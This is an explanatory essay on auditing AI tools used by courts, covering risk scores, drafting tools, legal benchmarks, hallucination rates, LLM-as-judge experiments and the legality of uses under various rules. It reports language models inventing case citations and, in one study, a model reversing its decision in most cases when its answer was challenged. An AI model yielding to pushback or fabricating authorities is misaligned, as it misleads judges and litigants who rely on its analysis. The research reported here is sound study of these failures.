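# Auditing AI used by judges beyond accuracy: legality, deference, error correction, attention, independence and public confidence

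## How judges use AI, and why an accuracy score is not enough

Judges use artificial intelligence (AI) mainly to predict and to write. In criminal courts, statistical tools estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit another offence, and judges see the estimate before they decide on release or sentence. Judges also use systems built on language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find law, summarise the parties' filings and draft orders. An accuracy score measures how often a tool is right, but courts need to know more than that because judges decide what to do with the tool's output. Using a tool can be unlawful even if the tool is accurate. Judges may follow it when it is wrong, or read less of the record because they have it, and the public may trust the resulting rulings less.

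### Risk scores and drafting tools

A risk score is a statistical estimate, shown to a judge, of how likely a defendant is to miss court or reoffend. The best-known American instruments for producing these scores are the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and COMPAS, a commercial product of Equivant. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judging, reports that most instruments in use appear to rest on classical statistics rather than machine learning. The PSA weighs nine factors. Its designers seem to have estimated the weights by logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, and then rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easier.

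A judge who hears bail cases makes many quick decisions a day. For each newly arrested defendant, the judge receives a score based on recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge reads the score, hears the lawyers and looks at the defendant. In one setting that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, the judge could then choose only release on a signature, a small cash bond or a large one. The judge may notice remorse or a gang tattoo, which the score cannot reflect, but may also be tired or put off by the defendant's manner.

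Drafting tools use a language model to research law, summarise filings or draft text for a judge. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, told the Washington Post how he uses one (Wu, 2026, *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*). He starts preparing for a hearing by uploading the filings, and the tool returns a timeline of the case and of each side's claims. A law clerk would need between half an hour and an hour to produce the same timeline. He may then ask the tool for questions to put to the lawyers, or for weak points in the plaintiff's argument. When a party moves for judgment without a trial, he uploads all the evidence; in an age discrimination case, he would ask the tool to pick out statements that look discriminatory. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has it draft the ruling after he has decided the outcome.

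Other judges work differently. Samantha Jessner of the Los Angeles County Superior Court asks a tool called Learned Hand for the controlling authorities on a point of California law. Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida, recently used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). Scott Schlegel, an appellate judge in Louisiana, published a step-by-step routine in *AI in Chambers* (2025). The model writes a bench memo (the briefing a judge reads before a hearing) only after preliminary legal research, and the prompts forbid it to take a position or draw legal conclusions.

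Judges Rodriguez and Schlegel both try to do their own thinking before considering the AI's output. These are their own accounts, however, and an outsider would have to check whether a court keeps to that sequence on a busy day.

The two kinds of tool fail in different ways. A risk score is a single number predicting whether an event will happen. A draft contains many statements of fact and law, any of which may be wrong, and it may leave out the precedent that decides the case. Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges*, a set of guidelines for American judicial officers, similarly distinguishes AI that classifies or predicts from generative AI, which produces new content.

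### How common the use is

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful estimate of AI use among American federal judges. The team, based mainly at Northwestern University, listed 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges and drew a random sample of 502, in proportion to the size of each group. In December 2025 they emailed the sample a five-minute questionnaire naming twelve AI products. All twelve were chatbots or legal research and drafting tools, so the results don't apply to risk scores.

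Of the 112 judges who responded to the survey, 61.6% had used at least one of the AI products in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, at 30.0%, followed by document review at 15.5%. Very few judges reported using AI for tasks closer to the ruling itself. Out of 110, two used it to draft documents for filing in a case, and two selected "make decisions".

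Random selection kept the researchers from choosing whoever was convenient to ask, but 390 of the 502 judges did not reply, and only six appeals judges took part. Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which assumes that the judges who did not reply resemble those who did. If none of the 390 had ever used AI at work, the share of users in the sample would be about 14%. If all of them had, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is believable, and the true share may well be near 60%, but the survey cannot establish that. The direction of the error is also unclear, since enthusiasts may have been more eager to reply and some users may have preferred to keep quiet.

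The answers also depend on how the question is worded. Later in the same questionnaire, 51% of judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work", although only 38.4% had answered "never" for every product on the list. Fifteen judges contradicted their earlier answers, and three of them had reported using AI weekly. The share of respondents who use AI is therefore about three-fifths or about half, depending on which question is used. Linna said in Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* that a random sample gives a good foundation for extrapolating to all federal judges, within the limits of any survey. Those limits are wide here because only 22.3% of the judges contacted responded. The headline *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (Thomsen, 2026) bases its claim about the whole federal bench on 69 judges who reported using AI.

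Judges answered the survey on behalf of their clerks, and some wrote that they did not know whether their clerks used AI. About a quarter had no official policy for their chambers. A judge in that position may unknowingly sign text that a language model helped write, so asking judges is a poor way for auditors to find out how a court uses these tools.

Use has also spread since the survey closed. Wu reports that the Los Angeles court announced a one-year pilot of Learned Hand in March 2026, for certain civil motions only, and that the company says its users include trial courts in ten states. The scale is much larger in China. *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), from the business news outlet Yicai, reports that courts in the city of Shenzhen alone had used AI in more than 600,000 cases.

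### What an audit is, and what it has to measure

An audit is a structured examination of an AI tool and its use in a court, carried out against stated criteria by someone able to report failures. One judge in the Northwestern survey described a less formal test. A clerk who had written a legal memo asked an AI, out of curiosity, to write one on the same question, and ten of the eleven cases in the AI's version did not exist. The result is alarming, but the test was not an audit, because the judge did not know which product the clerk had used, nobody had decided in advance what would count as failure, and no one could repeat the test.

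Some courts have come closer to an audit. Christopher Patterson, chief judge of a Florida circuit, told Wu that his court is trying out AI tools on old and active cases to see whether the tools are accurate and save time. An audit would also require written criteria and an examiner whom neither the vendor nor the court could silence. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) proposes a secure testing environment controlled by the judiciary, which would at least free courts from relying on vendors' demonstrations.

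A judge defers to an AI tool when they adopt its output because the AI produced it, whether or not the output is right. If a score favors release and the judge releases the defendant, the judge may have deferred or may have reached the same view unaided, and the case file looks the same either way. Telling deference from agreement requires a comparison with similar cases decided without the score.

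Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and to stop looking for contrary information. It does no visible harm when the tool is right, so it is easy to miss in ordinary use.

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones, and measuring it requires a separate rate for each. If a tool's drafts are sound 95 times in 100, a judge who signs every draft unread accepts all the good drafts and rejects none of the bad ones. Combining the two rates would make this judge appear right 95% of the time, a score that a careful judge might also get. A judge who distrusts the tool completely rejects all the bad drafts but accepts none of the good ones, and so loses the tool's benefits.

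### Three questions about one tool

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi sort the research on risk scores by three questions: whether the tool is valid, whether it predicts better than the judge, and whether the judge decides better with it than without it. A slightly simplified version of their notation makes the differences clear. Let Y be what actually happens, for instance that the defendant fails to appear. The tool predicts M = f(X), where X is the recorded information. The judge predicts H = g(X, U, ε), where U stands for facts about the case that never reach the database, such as remorse, and ε for noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's manner. The functions f and g describe how the tool and the judge turn information into a prediction.

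Validity concerns the distance between M and Y. The usual measure for risk scores is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who went on to offend had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. One systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial instruments, so the scores carry real but limited information. Plain accuracy would be a worse guide, because if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a useless tool that always predicts "no" is right more than 95% of the time.

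The tool beats the judge if M is closer to Y than H is. Researchers can test both in an experiment. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a language model the cases that human judges had decided under nearly identical conditions. The comparison is harder in real courts. Nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released, and researchers cannot observe H because a sentence may reflect retribution or deterrence as well as a forecast.

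The last question is how the decisions judges make with the tool's output compare with those they make alone.

A favorable answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. A valid tool may still do worse than judges, because judges can use U and the tool cannot. A tool that outperforms judges on its own may fail to help them, either because they ignore it or because they override it when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. A tool that is worse than the average judge could still improve decisions if it makes mistakes in different cases from the judge and the judge can tell which cases those are.

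Dyevre and Shahvaroughi borrow a comparison with drug trials, in which researchers first establish basic safety, then test a drug against a placebo or current best practice, and finally measure its effect on patients at scale. The analogy is useful for the order of the steps, but software, unlike a drug, often changes after approval. For example, a 2024 Stanford study found that two leading legal research tools made mistakes on 17% to 33% of queries. Wu reports that the vendors said their products had improved significantly since.

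Even validity is hard to assess for drafting tools. A risk score can be checked against whether the defendant appears in court, but no comparable event shows that an opinion is legally correct. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose to study risk scores partly for that reason. Some errors in a draft are indisputable, such as a citation to a case that does not exist, but competent lawyers disagree about others, such as whether a reading of a precedent is strained.

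### An invented example

Suppose a court tries two drafting tools on 1,000 draft orders each, and a clerk or judge reviews every draft before it is signed. The figures are invented, and for simplicity no draft has more than one error.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Drafts with an error | 100 | 50 |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 60% | 20% |
| Errors caught | 60 | 10 |
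| Errors left in signed orders | 40 | 40 |

Tools A and B are equally bad for the parties because each leads to 40 wrong orders. The number of errors that get through is the number of drafts times the tool's error rate times the share of errors that reviewers miss: 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.40 for tool A, and 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.80 for tool B. Tool B scores better on a benchmark because it errs half as often, but an accuracy score doesn't measure the share of errors that reviewers miss.

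The example assumes, plausibly, that reviewers do much worse with the better tool. Reviewers of tool A find a mistake in about one draft in 17, so they have good reason to stay alert. With tool B they find one in 100, and may conclude that checking is a formality. If they had kept catching 60% of errors, only 20 would have got through, and the court would have had the full benefit of the better tool. If they had caught only 10%, 45 would have got through, and tool B would have done more damage than tool A.

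Courts have rules for review. Rodriguez requires his staff to clear new AI tools with him first and to run AI-generated content through one of the established legal databases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*. Such rules may work well, but they don't show how many errors people find when they check. Schlegel pointed out in Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* that the stakes are higher than in a lawyer's office because if a judge signs an order with something wrong in it, "that's the law."

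### Six things to test

Counting errors, even after review, leaves out much of what matters about a court. An audit needs to test six things, which require different kinds of evidence.

Auditors check legality by comparing how the court uses the tool with what statutes and court rules allow, and no experiment can replace that comparison. To measure deference, researchers can run controlled experiments that vary the advice while keeping the case the same. Court records and trials with real risk scores show whether the effect also occurs in practice. Withdrawn rulings reveal some of the mistakes that were not caught before release. To measure the share of mistakes that reviewers catch, an examiner puts known mistakes into AI outputs and counts how many the reviewers find.

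Judicial attention is the time and thought a judge gives to the record, the arguments and the reasons in a case. Judges probably can't report it accurately from memory, so field trials, such as the national trial of a tool called JudgeGPT, and usage logs provide better evidence. Usage logs record who used a tool, when, what they asked and what answers they received. Judicial independence is a judge's freedom to decide without improper influence from government, parties, vendors or superiors. It depends partly on who controls the tool and who can read its logs. Auditors can learn some of this from contracts and the logs, but they also need interviews, because pressure from a superior may leave no written record.

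Public confidence is people's belief that courts decide fairly and deserve to be obeyed. Amy Cyphert, a law professor at West Virginia University, told Axios that AI could undermine this confidence when it is already at a historic low. Surveys can track confidence over time. Survey experiments can test whether AI changes it, because they give randomly assigned groups different accounts of how a judge used AI.

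## Tests of the tool alone: what legal benchmarks show and miss

The simplest part of an audit is testing the tool by itself, since this needs no judges and puts no litigant at risk. Most such tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with reference answers and a rule for scoring. LegalBench, which computer scientists and lawyers built in 2023, has 162 tasks from 36 data sources. Each task tests one kind of legal reasoning, such as spotting the legal issue in a set of facts or interpreting a statute. The builders run a model on the items in each task and count how many of its answers match the reference answers.

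### Who decides which answer is right

Counting correct answers works when each answer is a label, such as the type of a contract clause. Drafting tools produce memos and summaries, which are much harder to score. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, finds a weakness in every available method. Software that counts shared words would give "the court may dismiss" and "the court may not dismiss" nearly the same score. Software that compares meanings can tell whether two texts are on the same topic, but not whether they make the same argument. A second language model can grade the first, but then someone has to test the grader. Human grading is the most reliable method, but also the slowest.

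Human graders also disagree. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, showed two law graduates 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side, and asked which argument would be more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance.

One way around disagreement is to ask experts which answer they prefer. In a Stanford study, sixteen law professors wrote answers to 40 questions on contract law, then compared answers without knowing whether each came from a colleague or a language model. They preferred the model's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons (Toohey, 2026, *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*). But the professors were choosing the answer that would be better for a student, which, as Williams points out, doesn't measure correctness.

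A benchmark can also treat the average of many judges' decisions as the right answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares the sentences that 123 retired judges chose in two fictional criminal cases with sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude. The models came closer to the judges' average than the judges themselves did. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a program that printed the average every time would score perfectly without reading the case, and the average includes any mistake that most judges share.

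Williams would allow several answer keys, some shared by a community of practitioners and others private to one court. A score would then mean "right according to this group". Reporting scores this way is more honest than using a single key, although it gives whoever writes a key some influence over the courts that rely on it.

### Error rates for legal research tools

The best-known error rates for commercial legal research tools still come from a 2024 Stanford study, in which the tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested products that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a legal database and then passes what it finds to a language model. Vendors had marketed some of these products as free of hallucinations, meaning invented or false content. The Stanford team registered its method in advance, so it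 could not choose a way of counting afterwards that made the tools look better or worse. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that general-purpose models had failed on at least 58% of queries in a separate study.

An AI tool may cite a real case that doesn't support its claim. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender gives the example of asking the Westlaw and LexisNexis AI tools whether Missouri accepts a defense of temporary insanity. A tool might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a case that doesn't support that. A test that checks only whether the case exists would pass this answer. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should score whether the cited authority supports the claim for the right jurisdiction, date and stage of the case.

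Error rates also depend on what is counted. The Stanford figures are shares of queries, whereas *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) measures errors claim by claim. Suppose each answer makes ten claims, and each claim has an independent 2% chance of being wrong. About 18% of answers (1 − 0.98¹⁰) would then contain at least one mistake, yet the vendor could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy.

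*Commit or Abstain?* reports that the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Error rates also differ sharply between tasks. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every mention of a statute or precedent in the models' essays. The models got 66.9% of the precedents wrong but only 14.8% of the statutes, so a court that mainly wants help with statutes would learn little from the average of the two figures. The models did better when the researchers supplied the text of the law.

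Courts can't yet rely on software to check citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted errors into legal briefs and ran automatic detectors on them. The detector that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. Detectors reliably found cases that didn't exist, but they were unreliable on wrong page references and on real cases that the brief misrepresented. A busy reader is also likely to miss these errors.

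By the time of *Commit or Abstain?*, a public tracker of court cases with AI hallucinations had 2,203 entries, more than half of them from 2026. The tracker shows that the problem persists, but it can't provide an error rate because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were sound. None of these newer figures comes from repeating the Stanford test on the same products, so a court can't use them to check the vendors' claims of improvement since 2024.

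### Language models as judges

Researchers can also ask a model to decide a case rather than state the law. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that 61 American federal judges had decided in an experiment by the legal scholars Klerman and Spamann. In the case, a woman suffers severe injuries in a car that her friend is driving. Her damages for pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life come to $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law has no cap. The judge has to decide only which state's law applies.

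Klerman and Spamann varied three things. The first was whether the court sat in Wyoming, where a rule requires the law of the state where the accident happened, or in South Dakota, where a looser standard favors the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which they took to be the state where both parties lived. The second was which of two states was the accident site and which was the parties' home. The third was whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic, for instance a paramedic rather than a drug dealer. This produced eight versions. The judges had 50 minutes. GPT-5 decided each version 25 times, for 200 runs in all.

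GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs, and the judges did so 52% of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on either. Unlike GPT-5's runs, the judges were spread unevenly over the eight versions. If each version counts equally, the judges' figure rises to 61%, with about 77% under Wyoming's rule and 45% under South Dakota's standard.

The split matters because Posner and Saran doubt that the answer key for South Dakota is right. The standard lets a judge weigh several connections, including the place of injury, so a judge who chose the law of the accident state may have been using discretion rather than making a mistake. The Wyoming rule gives judges much less discretion, yet about a quarter of decisions departed from it. Only 31% of judges overall applied the Kansas cap, although 46% would have done so if everyone had followed the law. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought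 it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap as unconstitutional in 2019, after the experiment.

Results also depended on the model:

| Model | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
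| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1's 50% shows how an average can obscure a consistent pattern. The model always followed the South Dakota standard and never followed the Wyoming rule, probably because it defaulted to the law of the parties' home state regardless of what the court's own law required.

The earlier experiment, *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o an appeal from a war crimes conviction. The same appeal had already been decided by 31 federal judges and 91 law students. The defendant was either remorseful or defiant, and the precedent supported either upholding or reversing the conviction. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times, using summaries of the longest documents because the originals were too long for it to process. The groups differed most when the defendant was remorseful and the precedent supported upholding the conviction. In that version, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time,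 compared with about 91% of the students and only about 40% of the judges. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so the judges were free to depart from it. In twelve of fourteen reruns at different settings and on other models, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'.

Both experiments provide weaker statistical evidence than you might expect from the number of runs, because 200 runs of GPT-5 are like 200 answers from one person. The judges' answers came from 61 different people. If the model consistently misses something, it will miss it in every courtroom that uses the model.

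There is a good case that a judge who follows the law more strictly is a better judge, because litigants can predict the outcome and like cases end alike. Sympathy seems to have influenced the judges in the war crimes experiment, but none of them mentioned it in their written reasons, and a party can't appeal against an unstated reason. Legal realists argue, however, that written law is incomplete and that judges sometimes have to depart from it to avoid results the public would not accept.

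*Judge AI* also argues that if stricter rule-following made a better judge, law students would be better judges than experienced federal judges, which few people believe. This is not decisive, because students could be better at applying precedent in a one-hour exercise and worse at everything else a judge does. For courts, the value of strict rule-following depends on the job they give the tool. A judge should want it in a tool that drafts a memo on the law, because the judge can still decide to depart from the memo, but it is a much poorer measure of who should decide the case.

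### Whether a better advocate changes the outcome

Suttle, a legal scholar at Maynooth University, and Lillis, a computer scientist at University College Dublin, chose cases with no right answer, unlike the choice-of-law experiment, which was designed to have one. Their study was the basis for press reports in June 2026 that AI judges can be "very persuadable", such as The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026).

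Suttle and Lillis took 15 appeals on which the judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments in total, the same number for each side of every case. Twenty other model set-ups, some of them the same model with more or less time to reason, acted as judges. For each decision, an AI judge read the facts and one argument per side, always from different advocates, and named a winner. The experiment produced about 24,000 decisions.

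Because every advocate argued both sides, the merits of the cases should cancel out, and an advocate who wins much more than half the time must owe it to the arguments. Suttle and Lillis define a judge's persuadability for a pair of advocates as

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases each advocate won and n is the number of cases they argued against each other. If one advocate wins 75 cases out of 100, p = (75 − 25)/200 = 0.25, which is the distance from an even split.

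All twenty judges were persuadable. Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won on average 58% to about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairings, it won 63% to over 90% of the time. When the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of cases. For the large commercial models the figure was 11% to 18%, which is still a lot given that the order has no legal relevance.

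A low persuadability score can be a bad sign. GPT-5-nano, a small model, had the lowest average score when it ran with minimal reasoning, so an auditor who ran only the main test might have recommended it. But it was also the judge whose decisions changed 58% of the time with the order, and it abandoned its original view 82% of the time when it saw an argument for one side only. Its score was low because it couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones and was choosing more or less at random.

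In another follow-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its original decision in 11% of cases when it received the facts afresh with an argument for the other side, but in 55% when the same argument came as a reply to its earlier answer. GPT-5.1 did not show this weakness. With some tools, a judge who challenges an answer may therefore get agreement instead of a second analysis.

These experiments have no human comparison group, so they can't show that the models are easier to sway than human judges. Better lawyers presumably win more often before human judges too, and a good judge should be open to persuasion. Some of the effect seems to come from legal substance, since advocates did slightly better when they had a summary of the arguments from the real case. But the model judges consistently ranked GPT-4o as the weakest advocate and neither of the law graduates did, so the models were responding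 to something that trained readers didn't value. Courts already use drafting tools to summarize opposing filings, and it would be worth testing whether those summaries also favor the better-written brief.

### What New York's rules ask for

Courts have begun to write rules on the assumption that someone has measured what AI tools can do and how often they err. Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, read the state's court rules, judicial policies, bar reports and training materials on AI and listed the knowledge they call for. Under a model rule in force since June 2026, which individual judges may adopt, anyone who files AI-assisted papers is expected to understand the tool's capabilities and limitations. Training materials tell lawyers to ask whether a tool has a known error rate. A national ethics opinion that New York relies on allows a lawyer to check less if earlier testing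 gives a reasonable basis for trusting the tool.

All of this requires error rates for a particular tool on a particular task. Williams finds that nobody has produced them in a form lawyers or judges could use, and a New York State Bar Association committee concedes that independent benchmarks are not available. Instead of evidence, the institutions rely on training courses, checklists, written policies, mandatory human review and small pilots whose results nobody shares. When the court system's technology division approves a tool for judges and staff, it confirms that the tool is technologically safe, not that it suits any given task.

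Williams uses a Mississippi case, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, to illustrate the problem. A law firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of the firm's lawyers filed invented material anyway. The court ordered the lawyer to attend training on AI tools. Review and training probably prevent some errors, but without measurements a court can't tell how many, or how much checking is enough.

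Williams derives fifteen requirements for a system that would supply the missing evidence. The first is a separate failure rate, rather than one overall score, for each task and each kind of failure, such as invented citations, misquotations and misstated holdings. Users would then set their own limits, because a rate that is tolerable in an exploratory memo may be intolerable in a filed brief. The system should also compare the tool with current practice by measuring how often clerks make the same mistakes. Without that figure, a court can't tell whether a 5% error rate is an improvement.

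Public benchmarks rarely resemble a court's own work, which may include a 500-page scanned record. Williams therefore asks for a portable test kit that a court could run on its own files without exposing confidential material. The court would still need enough test cases, because a tool that makes no mistakes in 50 drafts could have a true error rate as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 300 drafts without a mistake.

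Benchmark results also go out of date. Vendors change their models, sometimes without changing the product's name, and an unchanged tool starts giving wrong answers when a legislature amends a statute or a higher court overrules a case. Williams would require retesting after any such change. Each result would list the tool's version, the task, the jurisdiction and the kind of documents, so that nobody applies a figure for short contracts to long trial records.

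American courts have relied on evidence of this kind for more than a decade. They accept software that sorts documents for disclosure in lawsuits because lawyers can check a sample and calculate how many relevant documents the software missed. A drafting tool that has written 500 drafts of the same kind also has an error rate, even though a single draft does not, and the first of the fifteen requirements depends on that rate. Williams therefore goes too far in thinking that statistical methods don't apply to drafting tools because each generated text is unique. The obstacle is the cost of having lawyers decide which of the 500 drafts are wrong.

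### The case for putting accuracy first

The best reason to start with accuracy is that it limits the damage even when people review the output carelessly. Reviewers can't miss more errors than the tool makes, so a tool that errs in 5% of drafts can introduce errors into at most 50 orders in 1,000, and one that errs in 0.1% can affect at most one, even if nobody reads the drafts before signing.

Accuracy matters even more for errors of omission, such as a missing precedent. Nothing in the draft points to what is absent, so a reviewer can find it only by redoing the research, which means the tool has saved no time. The more often the tool finds the right precedent, the less a court has to depend on reviewers repeating the research. Human judges make mistakes too, so rejecting an accurate tool would not eliminate error. Benchmarks are also an easy way to screen out poor tools. If a tool invents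 cases on a fifth of queries, there is little point in studying how judges behave when they use it.

This argument about the order of the tests is convincing, but the limit on damage holds only for the kinds of error that the benchmark counts, and only if the court's files resemble the test items. The limit is also not yet very reassuring. At the lower of the Stanford rates, 17%, it would be 170 bad answers in 1,000, and the number that did harm would depend almost entirely on the people checking.

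A test of the tool alone can't show whether using the tool is lawful, how judges and reviewers respond to it, or how it affects judicial independence and public confidence. It can't even show whether an accurate tool makes decisions more accurate. GPT-5 applied the Kansas cap every time the law required it, and many of the judges did not. Nobody knows what those judges would have done if they had seen GPT-5's draft, or whether they would have followed it just as readily if it had named the wrong state.

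## Statutes and court rules: testing whether a use is permitted

Whether a judge may use a drafting tool depends on the task. The law may allow a judge to use it to prepare a timeline but not to write the reasons for a decision. To test legality, an auditor lists how judges and clerks use the tool, finds the rule that governs each use, and checks the court's records to see whether people followed it. The auditor considers the tool's error rate in this test only where a rule mentions accuracy.

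### How an auditor runs the check

The auditor should list the tool's uses by checking usage logs and asking everyone who uses it, including clerks. Vendor brochures describe what the product can do and court policies describe what managers intended, so neither shows how people actually use it. For each use, the auditor records the task, the person doing it, the product and account, the documents entered, and whether the judge had already reached a decision. Entries such as "legal research" are too broad because they cover both searching a database by keyword and asking which precedents settle a particular set of facts. Only the second is likely to count as high-risk under European Union (EU) law.

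The auditor then matches each use to a rule and restates the rule so that it can be checked against records. For example, a rule that judges "do not delegate their decisions" is hard to check, but an auditor can easily check whether a judge wrote down the outcome before asking for a draft, because both steps leave a timestamp. The auditor also notes whether the rule binds judges or only advises them, since departing from advice is not unlawful.

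Finally, the auditor compares a sample of cases with the rule. Suppose a court requires judges to note the outcome before getting an AI draft, and the auditor samples 40 orders. In 25 cases the note came first, in five the draft came first, and in ten there is no record of which came first. Compliance in the sample is then between 62.5% and 87.5%, and the auditor should report the whole range. Dropping the ten unclear cases would give 83%, but that assumes judges who kept no record complied at the same rate as those who did.

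Testing whether a use is permitted is much easier if the court lists the permitted tasks in advance. Under the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial intelligence governance framework*, a pilot project could support judges only in tasks identified beforehand. Twenty-two volunteers, about 11% of the court's judges, took part between December 2025 and March 2026, according to the court's *Evaluation Report Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026). With such a list, an auditor can check the log for requests that are not on it.

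### How an accurate tool can fail

Some rules forbid using AI for a particular purpose, however well the tool works. *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), issued by the Conselho Nacional de Justiça, which oversees Brazil's courts, bars courts from relying, in the reasoning for a decision, on AI that assesses people's traits or behavior to predict reoffending. Better validation would not make COMPAS lawful for that purpose in Brazil. It is less clear whether the resolution bars the PSA, because a clerk could add up its nine factors by hand and the resolution covers only machine-based systems with some degree of autonomy.

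Other rules protect the parties' right to answer. Rule 2.9 of the American Bar Association's model code of judicial conduct, which most states follow in some form, bars judges from investigating the facts of a case independently. If a drafting tool searches the web and adds a fact about the defendant's business that neither side put in evidence, a judge who relies on it breaks the rule, even though the fact is true and would pass an accuracy test.

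The law may also require the person who decides a case to write the reasons personally. The Tribune's *AI’s use in legal decisions poses major risks* reports that in April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitration award based on invented authorities, on the ground that an arbitrator cannot delegate the decision. That argument would also apply if the authorities were real, but the delegation would be much harder to discover.

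Finally, a judge can break a rule before the tool produces anything. The interim policy announced in the New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025) bars anyone from uploading a document filed in any court to an AI program that runs outside the court system's control, even if the document is public. The stated reason is that a court might seal the record later, when it would be too late to take the document back. A New York judge who uploaded a publicly filed brief to the free version of ChatGPT for a summary would violate the policy even if the summary had no errors.

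### *Loomis* and methods that nobody can inspect

The leading American case on undisclosed methods is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk, and the judge referred to them when sentencing him to six years in prison. The vendor treated as a trade secret how COMPAS weighs its factors.

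Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. A defendant has a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and Loomis could not check the score's accuracy without knowing how the program had calculated it. He also argued that a score based on how groups of people behave denied him an individual sentence. He had some support from *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court set aside a death sentence because the judge had relied on parts of a report that the defense never saw.

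The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. Unlike Gardner, Loomis had seen the scores, and he could check the answers and public records that went into them. The trial judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. But for future cases, the court barred judges from relying on the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. It also required reports containing the score to carry written warnings, including one that the vendor's secrecy prevents disclosure of how the factors are weighed.

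The court's answer on accuracy is weak, because a defendant who confirms that every input is correct still can't tell whether the program gives too much weight to age. The program's formula is a trade secret, so a lawyer can't question it the way they could question a probation officer's impression that a defendant will reoffend. This difference weakens the best defense of the ruling, which is that judges have always relied on opinions with no visible formula, such as the officer's.

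An auditor can easily check the *Loomis* conditions that the warnings be attached and that the judge give independent reasons. A judge's statement that the score made no difference is much harder to verify, because the case file can't show whether the judge deferred to the score or independently agreed with it.

A party whose judge read an AI summary in private is in some ways worse off than Loomis, who at least saw the scores. The usual defense is that parties don't see a law clerk's memo either, which holds only if the summary just restates the record and the law, since both sides have had a chance to address those. Adding facts or leaving out an argument would defeat that defense, and parties who can't see the summary can't know whether it did either.

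### Lines drawn by function

The EU's AI Act, Brazil's resolution and Quebec's guidelines all sort uses mainly by function, but they divide them differently. The AI Act lists purposes that make a system "high-risk". One is helping a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts of a case. Courts may use high-risk systems, but the vendor and the court take on extra duties.

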